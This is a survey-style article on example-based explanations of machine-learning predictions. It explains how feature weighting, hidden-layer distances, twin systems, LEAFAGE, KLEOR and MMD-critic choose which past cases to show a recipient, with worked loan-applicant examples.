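# Example-based explanations and similarity weighted by what the recipient finds relevant

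## What an example-based explanation is and why similarity needs weights

An example-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's output by showing other cases, usually from its training data. For example, when a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, the loan officer sees a few similar past applicants and how their loans turned out. A feature attribution would instead score how much each input contributed to the prediction, and a rule would state conditions under which the model predicts default. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, sorts explanations into those built from features, examples and rules.

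A model here is a function that turns a description of a case into a prediction. The description consists of features, such as a loan applicant's income or years in their current job. Developers train the model on past cases with known outcomes, called training examples, and then apply it to new cases. The query is the case whose prediction needs explaining, and the recipient is the person who gets the explanation. The recipient may be the loan officer or the applicant.

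Example-based explanations are often tested on credit decisions. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents IBM's toolkit AI Explainability 360, has a loan officer compare the current customer with earlier customers who had similar profiles and whose repayment records fit the model's prediction. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a system that shows the query at the top of a table and five past cases below it. In the paper's illustration, the model had rated all six as bad risks. Four of the past cases had turned out badly, but the other had turned out well. Its oldest credit account was 150 months old, compared with 49 for the query. Whether that case belongs in the table depends on how much the age of the oldest account should count. The system splits every feature into yes-or-no features and ranks past cases by how many they share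 with the query, so each yes-or-no feature counts the same.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe in *Comparables XAI* the inference that the recipient has to draw from such a table. The recipient sees that the example and the query have similar attributes, and therefore expects them to have similar outcomes. They note that this inference fails if the available examples differ too much from the query to represent how the model decides on it. Estate agents face this problem when they value a house by the sale prices of others nearby, and they adjust those prices for differences in size or build quality.

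### The kinds of example

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys methods that show real data points instead of generated ones. It distinguishes kinds of examples by how they relate to the query and to the model.

A similar example, or nearest neighbour, is the training example closest to the query. Jin and colleagues define it by its features alone, so the model may predict something different for it than for the query. Poché and colleagues warn that a neighbour with a different prediction confuses the recipient.

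A counterfactual example is the closest case for which the model makes a different prediction. It helps answer a "what if" question. For example, someone refused a loan could be shown a similar applicant who had a higher income and got the loan.

A semi-factual example is as far from the query as possible while still getting the same prediction. It supports an "even if" statement, such as "the model would refuse this applicant even if they had twice the savings."

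An influential example is a training example whose removal would change the trained model a lot. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, mainly mean this causal link when they write about example-based methods, and they value it for finding faults in models and data. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, studied how to select a few influential documents for a reader who cannot go through thousands. Common selection methods, such as taking the highest-ranked documents, often did worse than random selection on their measure of relevance.

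A prototype stands for a whole class or region of the data, such as a typical defaulter. It need not resemble the query closely.

The focus here is on similar examples and prototypes. Counterfactuals and semi-factuals also need a measure of distance, but they raise further questions about which changes are realistic and which a person could make.

### Precedents, and whether they reflect the model

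Case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past case and adapting its solution, is older than the effort to explain neural networks. It grew out of Roger Schank's work on human memory in the early 1980s. The first such system, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, answered questions about the travels and meetings of the former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gives the example of a physician who sees a patient, remembers a similar one from two weeks earlier, and reuses the earlier diagnosis and treatment. The paper adds that the resemblance must lie in the important symptoms and not, say, in hair colour, so some judgement about which features matter was part of the idea from the start.

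The full case-based reasoning cycle has four steps, which Aamodt and Plaza named retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. An example-based explanation usually uses only retrieval. A separate search finds precedents after the model has made its prediction, so the model may have reached that prediction in a way that has little to do with them.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier keeps all its training examples, finds the k closest to the query and gives the query the class that most of them have (Cunningham and Delany, 2020, *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*), so its neighbours are the reason for its output. For any other model, the retrieved neighbours only stand in for the reason. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, defends using them because most learning methods tend to put similar cases in the same class, but grants that some similar pairs will always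 fall on opposite sides of a model's decision boundary.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is the degree to which the explanation makes sense to the recipient. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the two must be kept separate because an explanation can have either without the other. They worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but incorrect account of the model's reasoning. They also argue that people's success with an explanation is no evidence of its faithfulness. For example, a system could highlight random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because the better-looking explanations accompany correct answers,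 but the highlighting would not show them how the model works.

A faithfully chosen example can still give the recipient a false belief about the model. Poché and colleagues give the case of two objects that are both red and both round. The recipient may suppose that the colour made them similar when the model responded to the shape. There is also no agreed test for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

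### Distance, scale and weight

To find the nearest training example, a program needs a number for how far apart two cases are. The weighted Euclidean distance between cases *a* and *b* is

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of feature *i* in the two cases, and $w_i$, which is zero or more, is the weight of that feature. The program takes the difference in each feature, squares it, multiplies it by the weight, adds up the results and takes the square root. If all weights are 1, this is ordinary straight-line distance. A weight of 0 removes a feature altogether, which is what the physician does with hair colour. A weight of 4 has the same effect as doubling every difference in that feature, because the squaring comes before the weighting. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking of neighbours, since multiplying all of them by the same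 number stretches every distance equally.

In *On pattern classification with weighted dimensions*, Mollah (2025) draws the neighbourhoods that different weights produce. When two features have equal weights, the points at a given distance from the query form a circle. Unequal weights stretch the circle into an ellipse along the feature with the smaller weight, so the search reaches further in that direction.

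The differences do not have to be squared. Cunningham and Delany's basic formula adds up absolute differences, and powers higher than two are also possible. Raising the power increases the influence of one large difference relative to several moderate ones. In their illustration, the point (1, 1) is 4 units from (5, 1) whatever the power, but its distance from (4, 4) is 6 with absolute differences, 4.24 with squares and 3.78 with cubes. The nearest neighbour is therefore (5, 1) with absolute differences or squares, and (4, 4) with cubes.

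A more ordinary difficulty is that the choice of units can change which past case is nearest to the query. Suppose that incomes in a lender's records span 100,000 dollars and years in the job span 20. Past applicant A differs from the query by 20,000 dollars and 20 years, and past applicant B by 90,000 dollars and 2 years. With income in thousands of dollars and time in years, the unweighted Euclidean distance from the query is 28.3 for A and 90.0 for B, so A is much nearer. With time in months, the distances are 240.8 for A and 93.1 for B, so B is nearer.

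The manual for *TMVA*, a data-analysis toolkit, states that when features have different units, the one with the wider spread carries more weight in the Euclidean distance. An unscaled distance therefore already weights the features, though nobody chose the weights. The usual remedy is to put all features on a common scale. Min–max scaling subtracts a feature's lowest value and divides by its range, so that every value falls between 0 and 1. *Mathematical Formulation and Comparative Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026), a study of which land suits maize, uses this method because one feature is potassium in milliequivalents per 100 grams and another is rainfall in millimetres. The z-score instead subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Pinheiro, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, describe scaling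 as an attempt to give all features the same weight, and they count nearest-neighbour methods among those that require it.

### Two loan applicants

After min–max scaling, A differs from the query by 0.2 in income and 1.0 in years in the job, and B differs by 0.9 and 0.1. With equal weights, A's distance is $\sqrt{0.2^2+1.0^2}=1.02$ and B's is $\sqrt{0.9^2+0.1^2}=0.91$, so B is the nearest neighbour. If income is given enough more weight than years in the job, A becomes the nearest neighbour instead.

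| Weights (income, years in job) | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.02 | 0.91 | B |
| 4, 1 | 1.08 | 1.80 | A |
| 1, 4 | 2.01 | 0.92 | B |

A weight much smaller than 4 also changes the result. A becomes the nearer one once income weighs about 1.29 times as much as years in the job, and two sensible loan officers might easily disagree by that much.

Scaling also doesn't settle in advance how much each feature should count. If adding a single applicant with a very high income widens the income range from 100,000 dollars to a million, every scaled income difference shrinks to a tenth of what it was. B is then nearer even with weights of 4 and 1, at 0.21 against 1.00. Pinheiro and colleagues include a scaling method that resists such outliers by using the median and the middle half of the data, but choosing that method is also a decision about how much a difference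 in income should count.

How much weighting helps depends on the data. Mollah compared an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier with one that gives more weight to the features that best separate the classes. Weighting raised average accuracy from 81 to 94 per cent on leukaemia data, which record the activity of many genes in few patients, and from 75 to 83 per cent on similar colon cancer data. On a diabetes dataset, accuracy rose only from 72.8 to 73.0 per cent. Equal weights seem to do most harm when many irrelevant features together outweigh the few that matter. However, these results measure classification accuracy, and weights that predict well may not pick the examples that best explain another model's prediction.

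Hüllermeier doubts that a default Euclidean distance is usually meaningful, and the same doubt applies to fixed weights, because the importance of one feature can depend on the value of another. Years in the job may matter a lot for an employee of 40 and not at all for a pensioner. A measure that allowed for this would be more complicated, and a recipient who cannot see why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other. A distance is also hard to interpret on its own. A loan officer cannot tell from the figure 0.91 whether B is close enough to the query to serve as a precedent.

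The weights can be left equal after the features are scaled, or they can come from the model or the recipient. Model-derived weights are estimates of how much the model relies on each feature, and there are several methods for making them. Recipient-derived weights are based on what the recipient says is relevant, or what their behavior or test results show they treat as relevant. Suppose the bank's model relies mostly on income, while the loan officer regards a long spell in one job as the best sign of a safe borrower. Model-derived weights would then select A, and recipient-derived weights B. If A defaulted and B repaid, the officer would see a precedent for refusing the loan with the first set of weights and for granting it with the second, although the model's prediction is the same. Whose weights should decide which case the officer sees?

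## How nearest-neighbour explanations choose their examples

Most researchers who build nearest-neighbour explanations take the similarity weights from the model. They usually set up a twin system, in which a black-box model makes the predictions and a separate case-based system searches the same training data for cases to explain them. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) define the term narrowly, requiring that the search receive some description of what the network has learned, normally a set of feature weights, and that the case-based system leave the predicting to the network.

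For example, a network that predicts house prices can explain a prediction by giving the sale prices of similar houses. This only works if the network is reasonably accurate, the weights used to measure similarity match how the network makes its predictions, and the recipient knows enough about houses to see how the examples relate to the house being priced.

### Distance on the inputs and inside the network

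The simplest measure is unweighted Euclidean distance on scaled inputs. It does not use the model, so it gives the same neighbours whichever model the bank has trained, and Poché and colleagues note that it reflects the data more than the model. *LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a classifier that labels houses as high or low value by area alone. Unweighted distance also counts the age of the house, so it can rank a house of similar age above one of nearly the same area.

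Another option is to measure distance inside the model. A neural network turns its inputs into a list of numbers, turns that list into another, and so on through several layers until it reaches an output. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the list in a late one is the network's latent representation of the case. If $h_j(a)$ is the *j*-th number in the last hidden layer for case *a*, the distance is

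$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_j \left(h_j(a)-h_j(b)\right)^2}$$

Caruana and colleagues proposed this in 1999 for a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Two patients with different symptoms count as similar if the network represents them with nearly the same numbers. According to Keane and Kenny, the 1999 paper reported no detailed results or user trials, although later reviews regularly cite it as the standard work on case-based explanation.

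A recent method can search for similar examples using any layer of a network, not just the last. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network with 20 convolutional layers, on three collections of small images. At each layer, they then found the training images most similar to a test image, using cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size.

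For a picture of a blue car on a white background, the earliest layers returned images with similar colours and textures but little similarity in shape. The middle layers returned cars with similar bonnets and headlights. The deepest layers returned vehicles more generally, some of which looked quite unlike the query. Which images count as similar therefore depends on the layer, and somebody has to choose one. The choice can matter a lot. On one of the three collections, layer 15 returned images from several wrong classes, although layers 16 and 19 worked well.

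Dong and colleagues' system makes its own prediction by a k-nearest-neighbour vote among the retrieved images, so the examples explain that vote and not ResNet18's output. Under Keane and Kenny's definition, this would not be a twin system. Dong and colleagues show that the vote is about as accurate as ResNet18 when the layer is well chosen. However, two classifiers that each get 90 of 100 images right can disagree on 20 of them, so similar accuracy doesn't show that the neighbours explain the original network.

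Another weakness of distance in a hidden layer is that it counts every hidden number equally, even though the network's output may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. The numbers also have no names. A loan officer can see that two applicants have similar incomes, but "unit 57 was similarly active" would mean nothing to them.

### One set of weights for every query

Weights on the inputs avoid the problem of nameless numbers. Shin and colleagues, at a Korean research university, began to pair networks with case-based systems in this way around 1999. Keane and Kenny credit them with the first true twin systems. One of their weights, called sensitivity, measures how much the network's predictions change without a feature:

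$$S_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left|f(x)-f(x_{i\to 0})\right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for training case *x*, $x_{i\to 0}$ is the same case with feature *i* set to zero, and *n* is the number of training cases. The program sets the feature to zero in each case, records how far the prediction moves, and averages the results. It then uses $S_i$ as the weight $w_i$ in the weighted distance.

Even these weights depend partly on how the data is scaled. After min–max scaling, zero is the lowest value on record, so the formula measures what would happen if everyone had the lowest income. After z-scoring, zero is the average, and the same network can get different weights.

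The Korean group tried three other ways of extracting weights and found that the best one varied with the dataset. A more basic limitation is that all these weights are global, meaning the same for every query. A single weight for years in the job would be a compromise that is wrong for both employees and pensioners.

Park and colleagues, from the same group, found that local weights, which differ from query to query, worked much better. But these weights came from a network trained to produce weights instead of predictions, so the method could not explain an existing network.

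### Weights fitted around each query

In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) found a way to get local weights from any model they could query for predictions. Their example was a network that predicts a drinker's alcohol level from weight, sex, the length of the drinking session, the last meal and the number of units drunk.

The method makes artificial cases by changing one feature of the query by a small amount, many times for each feature, and runs the network on each case to get a prediction. It then fits a linear regression to these cases, giving more influence to those closest to the query. The regression coefficients show how fast the prediction changes with each feature near the query, and their absolute values become the feature weights. An ordinary nearest-neighbour search with these weights then finds the real case in the training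 data that is closest to the query.

Weighting by closeness matters because the relationship may be curved. Alcohol level, for example, rises for a while after someone stops drinking and then falls. A straight line fitted to the whole curve would miss this, but a line fitted close to the query has nearly the right slope there.

In one example, the query is a 79-kilogram man who drank 9.9 units over 200 minutes, with a predicted reading of 26. The system retrieves a 70-kilogram man who drank 9.6 units over 270 minutes and whose reading was 21. It also uses the regression to write a short text that attributes the lower reading to the longer session and the smaller amount. In another example, the query is a person who had drunk nothing. Weight and sex make no difference to the prediction around that point, which global weights could not have reflected, and the system lists the amount drunk as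 the only important feature.

Nugent and Cunningham themselves judged these explanations convincing, but did not test them on users. The method is also slow for large jobs because, as Poché and colleagues point out, it must generate new artificial data around each query. LIME made the same basic idea much better known in 2016. It is a feature-attribution method that also perturbs a query and fits a linear model, but it shows the recipient the coefficients instead of using them to find cases.

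### COLE: searching among feature attributions

Local weights describe the model near the query, but the search applies them to training cases that may be far from it. Kenny and Keane (2019) avoid this problem in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*. Their method, Contributions Oriented Local Explanations (COLE), describes every case, including each training case, by how much each of its features contributed to the model's prediction for that case.

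In a linear model, the contribution of feature *i* is its value times its weight, $c_i = x_i w_i$. The prediction is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. COLE ignores the original values and compares the contributions:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i \left(c_i(a)-c_i(b)\right)^2}$$

For a linear model this adds little. The weights are the same for all cases, so $c_i(a)-c_i(b)=w_i(a_i-b_i)$, and the formula becomes the usual weighted distance with $w_i^2$ as the weights. It makes more difference for a non-linear network, where the effective weight of a feature changes from case to case and can't simply be read from the model. Kenny and Keane estimate the contributions directly with existing attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which trace a prediction back through the network and divide it among the inputs. When there are several classes, they trace back from the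 class the network predicted for that case.

For images, the method uses a hidden layer, because single pixels mean little. In the simplest case, it multiplies each number in that layer by the weight connecting it to the predicted class. Unlike plain hidden-layer distance, the resulting distance excludes numbers that have no influence on the prediction. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) adds that the neighbours found this way tend to have the same predicted class as the query, and for the same reasons.

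One of Kenny and Keane's examples is a handwritten 6 that the network took for a 0. The three nearest neighbours were all 0s that looked like 6s. This suggests where the mistake came from, and a developer could check how many such 0s the training data contain. In their tests, COLE reproduced the network's predictions better on average than the other weightings.

### Four measures applied to one applicant

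A small made-up model shows how differently these measures can behave. Suppose a bank scores applicants by three features: income, years in the current or last job (both scaled from 0 to 1), and whether they are employed (1) or retired (0). The score is

$$f = 4\times\text{income} + 2\times\text{years}\times\text{employed}$$

so that years in the job count for employees only. The query is a pensioner with an income of 0.50 and 0.9 for years, and there are three past applicants to choose from:

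- C is a pensioner with an income of 0.55 and 0.1 for years.
- D is a pensioner with an income of 0.35 and 0.9 for years.
- E is an employee with an income of 0.50 and 0 for years, who has only just started work.

For the global weights, suppose 90 per cent of past applicants were employed, and income and employees' years both averaged 0.5. The sensitivities are then 2.0 for income and 0.9 for each of the other features. The local weights at the query are 4 for income, 0 for years and 1.8 for employment. COLE uses the contributions that Integrated Gradients would give.

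| Measure | Distance to C | Distance to D | Distance to E | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.35 | D |
| Global weights | 0.76 | 0.21 | 1.28 | D |
| Local weights | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.34 | C |
| COLE | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 | E |

Plain distance and global weights choose D because D has the same job history as the query, even though the model does not use job history for pensioners. Local weights correctly exclude job history and choose C. COLE chooses E and treats the match as perfect because the model scored both people on income alone, and their incomes are the same.

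E may well be the most faithful of the three examples, but a loan officer would probably be baffled to see a new employee used as a precedent for someone who has retired after a long career. The similarity is in the contributions, which an ordinary table of applicants doesn't show. So a method that follows the model more closely can produce examples that make less sense to the recipient, at least unless the explanation also includes what made the cases similar.

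Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) address this problem for images in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*. They highlight the parts that connect the query to its explanatory cases, rather than only showing whole pictures side by side.

### LEAFAGE

LEAFAGE, the method of Adhikari and colleagues, combines local weights with a display of contrasting cases. It works for any model that sorts cases into two classes, and needs only the training data and the model's predictions.

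LEAFAGE starts by finding the training case nearest to the query for which the model predicts the other class. The boundary between the classes should run close to that case. LEAFAGE then collects the training cases around it, taking equal numbers from each class, and fits a linear classifier to them, on the assumption that even a very crooked boundary is roughly straight over a short stretch. Unlike Nugent and Cunningham's method, LEAFAGE uses only real cases and fits the linear model around the boundary instead of around the query.

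The linear classifier has a coefficient $w_i$ for each feature. The importance of a feature for query *z* is the absolute value of $w_i z_i$, and the recipient sees these scores in a bar chart. The coefficients also go into the measure that ranks the training cases:

$$b(t)=\left|\,w\cdot t-w\cdot z\,\right|\times d(t,z)$$

Here *t* is a training case, $w\cdot t$ is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by its coefficient, and $d$ is the plain Euclidean distance. The first factor is small if the local model gives the two cases nearly the same score. The second factor keeps the search close to the query, because the local model is unreliable further away.

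The recipient then sees two tables. One lists the five cases most similar to the query that the model assigns to the same class, and the other lists the five most similar cases from the opposite class. For a house that the model rates as high in value, the tables might show that comparable low-value houses have less living area.

The formula can treat two different cases as a perfect match because its first factor compares total scores, not individual features. In the earlier lending example, suppose that applicant A's scaled income is 0.2 higher than the query's and A's years in the job 1.0 lower. If the coefficient for income is five times that for years, the differences cancel out: 5 × 0.2 − 1 × 1.0 = 0. Then $b$ is zero, and A counts as a perfect match despite differing on both features. The second factor can't correct this, since zero times any distance is zero. Adhikari and colleagues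 acknowledge that two different cases can have a dissimilarity of zero. Exact cancellation should be rare in real data, but near-cancellation has much the same effect.

The LEAFAGE paper tested whether the local linear model matched the original model in 36 combinations of dataset and classifier, with LIME for comparison. LIME did significantly better in 11 of the 18 combinations with linear classifiers. The paper reports that LEAFAGE was better in 5 of the 18 with non-linear classifiers, and concludes that it is the stronger method for such models. I think this conclusion is too generous, because on the paper's own averages for the non-linear classifiers, LEAFAGE was ahead in seven combinations, behind in eight and level in three. Its clearest gains were on decision trees and on artificial data where both methods did poorly. The tests also concern the linear model and not the examples, so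 they can't show that the retrieved houses were well chosen.

The user study is more informative. Adhikari and colleagues recruited 114 people online, of whom 86 passed the attention checks. Participants imagined that they were buying a house and that an AI application rated houses as low or high in value. They saw forty houses with the application's ratings, along with feature importances, examples, both or neither. They rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5. They then took a test of understanding, predicting how the application would rate another, similar house.

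| Explanation | "I understand how it made the prediction" | "It made me more confident" | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 3.52 | 8.40 |
| Feature importance | 3.92 | 3.68 | 7.20 |
| Examples | 4.07 | 3.98 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.13 | 3.98 | 8.56 |

People did significantly worse on the test with feature importances than with no explanation, even though they felt they understood more. Some said they could not tell what value of a feature would change the prediction. Examples did not have this drawback, but people did only slightly better with them than with no explanation, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the examples made people more confident without clearly helping them predict what the model would do.

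Adhikari and colleagues suspect the test was too easy to show a benefit, which seems plausible given how well people did without help. The study also had no group that saw plain nearest neighbours, so it gives no evidence on whether the LEAFAGE measure picks better examples than a simpler distance would.

### When the nearest case is not the most convincing

All the measures so far treat the most similar case as the best example. *Explanation oriented retrieval* (Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues, 2004) argues that a less similar case can be more convincing. Suppose a system judges that you are over the drink-drive limit after nine units. If it cites someone much like you who was over the limit after nine and a half, you might reply that they had drunk more than you. Someone who was over the limit after only six units would be a stronger precedent. In general, a case between the query and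 the class boundary supports the prediction better than one on the far side of the query, because the prediction was less certain for that case and still turned out to be right.

Doyle and colleagues therefore replaced similarity with a measure of explanation utility. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, give the formula. A case whose class differs from the one predicted for the query has a utility of zero. For any other case *x* and query *q*, the utility is

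$$\text{Exp}(x,q)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i(x_i,q_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the utility of the difference in feature *i*. A domain expert draws a curve for it. If the prediction is "over the limit", the curve for units drunk is high for people who drank less than the query and low for people who drank more. It also falls off gently for people who drank far less, because they are no longer very comparable. In a test with nine queries, an expert preferred the case chosen in this way eight times. The exception was a query for which the nearest neighbour was identical to it.

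These curves let people's judgement influence which examples are chosen, a choice the twin systems leave to the model. They are laborious to make because each feature needs a separate curve for each class, so five features and two classes require ten curves.

Cummins and Bridge designed KLEOR to find such cases without the curves. It uses the ordinary similarity measure and the nearest miss, which is the case most similar to the query that belongs to a different class. The boundary should lie between the query and the nearest miss, so a good explanation case should lie there too.

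Sim-Miss, one of three versions, picks the case in the query's class that is most similar to the nearest miss. Suppose the query had nine units and was over the limit, other people over the limit had eight and a half, seven and six, and the nearest miss had five. If everything else is equal, Sim-Miss picks the person with six, whereas a nearest-neighbour search picks the one with eight and a half.

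This can go wrong if the cases of one class form separate clusters, because the chosen case may then lie beyond the nearest miss. Global-Sim prevents this by requiring the case to be more similar to the query than the nearest miss is. But a case can meet that condition by being very similar on one or two features while its other features lie well outside the range between the query and the nearest miss. Attr-Sim therefore checks each feature separately and prefers the case with the most features that meet the condition.

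When a classifier takes a vote among three neighbours, one of them may belong to the other class but still lie on the query's side of the boundary, which would make it a misleading nearest miss. KLEOR instead uses the nearest case of the other class that is less similar to the query's closest same-class neighbour than the query is. That case should lie across the boundary.

Cummins and Bridge tested the methods on breathalyser data from 127 people in Dublin pubs. They first counted how often each method found no suitable case and used the nearest neighbour of the same class instead. Then they showed 30 staff and students pairs of cases chosen by different methods, and asked which one better convinced them of a prediction. Each method appeared in 90 comparisons.

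| Method | Fell back on nearest neighbour | Preferred | Other case preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-drawn curves | 5% | 14 | 70 |
| Sim-Miss | 20% | 61 | 24 |
| Global-Sim | 41% | 36 | 47 |
| Attr-Sim | 24% | 57 | 27 |

Participants preferred Sim-Miss to the expert-drawn curves by 27 to 2. Sixteen had already heard of marginal precedents, which might have biased them, but those who had not still preferred Sim-Miss by 13 to 1. Cummins and Bridge were surprised and suggest that the curves may have been wrong for this domain. If so, asking experts to specify in advance what makes a precedent convincing may be less reliable than it sounds.

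However, Cummins and Bridge excluded every pair in which a method had fallen back on the nearest neighbour, so their study lacks the most obvious comparison, between KLEOR's choices and ordinary nearest neighbours. The direct evidence that marginal cases convince people more still comes from one expert and nine queries. Cummins and Bridge also showed participants only correct predictions. A method that finds the most persuasive precedent will do so for wrong predictions too, and the study didn't test whether this would mislead people.

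Cases near the boundary call for caution for two other reasons. They are more likely than others to have incorrect labels or measurements, and they can hide how close a decision was. Cummins and Bridge describe a vote in which two neighbours with a similarity of 0.4 each outweigh one with a similarity of 0.75, by 0.80 to 0.75. A single strong precedent for the winning side would not show how close the vote was. Cummins and Bridge suggest showing a case for each of the closely competing outcomes.

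### Costs and limits

A simple search computes the distance from the query to every training case, which is slow with large datasets or long lists of hidden numbers. Faster search techniques exist, and much of the other work is done only once. On a 2019 laptop, Kenny and Keane's program took about 40 seconds to compute the contributions for 67,557 cases with 126 features, and nearly two hours for 60,000 images with 1,000 hidden features each. After that, a new query took less than 30 seconds to process, and the search itself took less than a twentieth of a second. A bank that retrains its model would have to compute the contributions again.

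Sparse data are harder to deal with, because no measure can retrieve a good precedent that isn't in the dataset. If the bank has few records of self-employed applicants, the nearest one may still be very different from the query. Sparse data can also make the weights in the local methods less reliable, since these methods may need nearby cases to estimate them. With the settings Adhikari and colleagues used, LEAFAGE takes ten cases per feature from each class. For a model with 30 features, it takes 300 cases from each class, and in a small dataset many of them will be far from the query.

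Neighbours from a different class are easy to remove, but the result depends on whether class means the model's prediction or the actual outcome. LEAFAGE uses the prediction, while KLEOR and explanation-oriented retrieval use the outcome. If a lending model rates an applicant a bad risk, filtering by outcome would hide every similar applicant whom the model also rated a bad risk but who repaid. Those cases may be the loan officer's best evidence that the model is wrong about the present applicant. If the purpose is to help the officer decide, and not just to defend the prediction, it seems better to filter by prediction and show the real outcomes.

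Finally, weights taken from a model are only as accurate as the method that extracts them. Poché and colleagues cite research that questions whether attribution methods capture what happens inside a network, and any errors in those methods carry over to COLE. Poché and colleagues also find no agreement on which of the distances is best. Recipients can struggle with the results too. Some participants in the LEAFAGE study found the tables of houses overwhelming, though they listed only five features, and Cummins and Bridge saw an expert struggle to compare cases with 14 features. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, warn that the relevance of a retrieved case may not be clear to the person who sees it.

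## How prototype explanations choose and match their examples

A nearest-neighbour search can return any of the bank's past applicants. A prototype method first selects a small set of representative cases from the records, then explains each query with a case from that set. With only ten prototypes, a loan officer could get to know all of them. But the best prototype for a query will usually be less similar to it than the query's nearest neighbour is.

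A prototype method selects a set of cases and chooses which of them to show for a given query. Both steps need a similarity measure, but the measures can differ. For example, the study in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) selected prototypes of each class with one measure, then used another, computed inside a neural network, to test whether explanations made by people or by programs were closer to those prototypes.

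The simplest way to choose the set is to keep the distance from each training case to its nearest prototype as small as possible:

$$f(P)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p\in P} d(x_i,p)$$

Here *P* is the set of prototypes, and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the training cases. Finding the best *P* is known as the *k*-medoids problem. Trying every set would take too long, so programs usually build one greedily, adding whichever case improves the total most at each step. The formula uses the same distance *d* to choose the prototypes and to match them to a query, so any feature weights in *d* affect both.

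### MMD-critic: typical cases and the ones they miss

*Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that typical examples alone encourage people to over-generalise. Its method, MMD-critic, therefore selects both prototypes, which represent the common cases, and "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections of data differ. The method tries to make the prototypes resemble a miniature version of the whole dataset. It scores the similarity of two cases with a kernel, usually $k(a,b)=\exp(-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The number γ sets how fast it falls. As Jitkrittum (2017) explains in a talk on the paper, minimising the squared discrepancy is the same as maximising

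$$J(S)=\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)$$

where *S* is the set of *m* prototypes. The first term rewards prototypes that are similar to many training cases. The second penalises prototypes that are similar to each other.

Suppose a bank wants prototypes for ten past defaulters. Six were employees with low incomes, three were self-employed, and one was a wealthy pensioner. For simplicity, let the similarity be 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The table shows the value of *J* after adding a case from each group to the best choices from earlier steps.

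| Next prototype | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income employee | **0.20** | 0.20 | **0.44** |
| Self-employed | −0.40 | **0.40** | 0.24 |
| Wealthy pensioner | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The greedy search picks an employee, then a self-employed applicant, then a second employee. It picks the second employee rather than the pensioner because two employees and one self-employed applicant are closer to the proportions in the data.

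To find criticisms, the method computes a witness function for every remaining case, which is the case's average similarity to all the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. In the example it is −0.07 for the employees, −0.03 for the self-employed and 0.10 for the pensioner. The pensioner has the largest absolute value, so it becomes the first criticism. When the method selects several criticisms, an extra term favours a varied set.

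The greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63 per cent of the best possible *J* if adding a prototype never lowers *J* and each addition helps less as the set grows. The example breaks the first condition, since adding the pensioner at the third step would lower *J* from 0.40 to 0.33. Jitkrittum gives a condition on the kernel that secures the guarantee, but it is very strict. With ten cases, the similarity between any two different cases would have to be below about 1/1,177 of a case's similarity to itself. Under such a kernel, every case is unlike every other, which defeats the purpose of measuring similarity. The greedy search may still work well with ordinary kernels, but this version of the guarantee does not show that it does.

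On handwritten digits, a classifier that gave each new digit the class of its nearest prototype did at least as well with MMD-critic's prototypes as with those of competing methods. On photographs of dogs, the criticisms included dogs in costumes and a black-and-white picture. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo ran a pilot study in which people assigned a new picture to one of six groups, such as kinds of fox. They got 87.5 per cent right with prototypes and criticisms, 75 per cent with prototypes only, 55 per cent with random examples and 56 per cent with all the images. Only four people took part, so the difference between the first two figures means very little.

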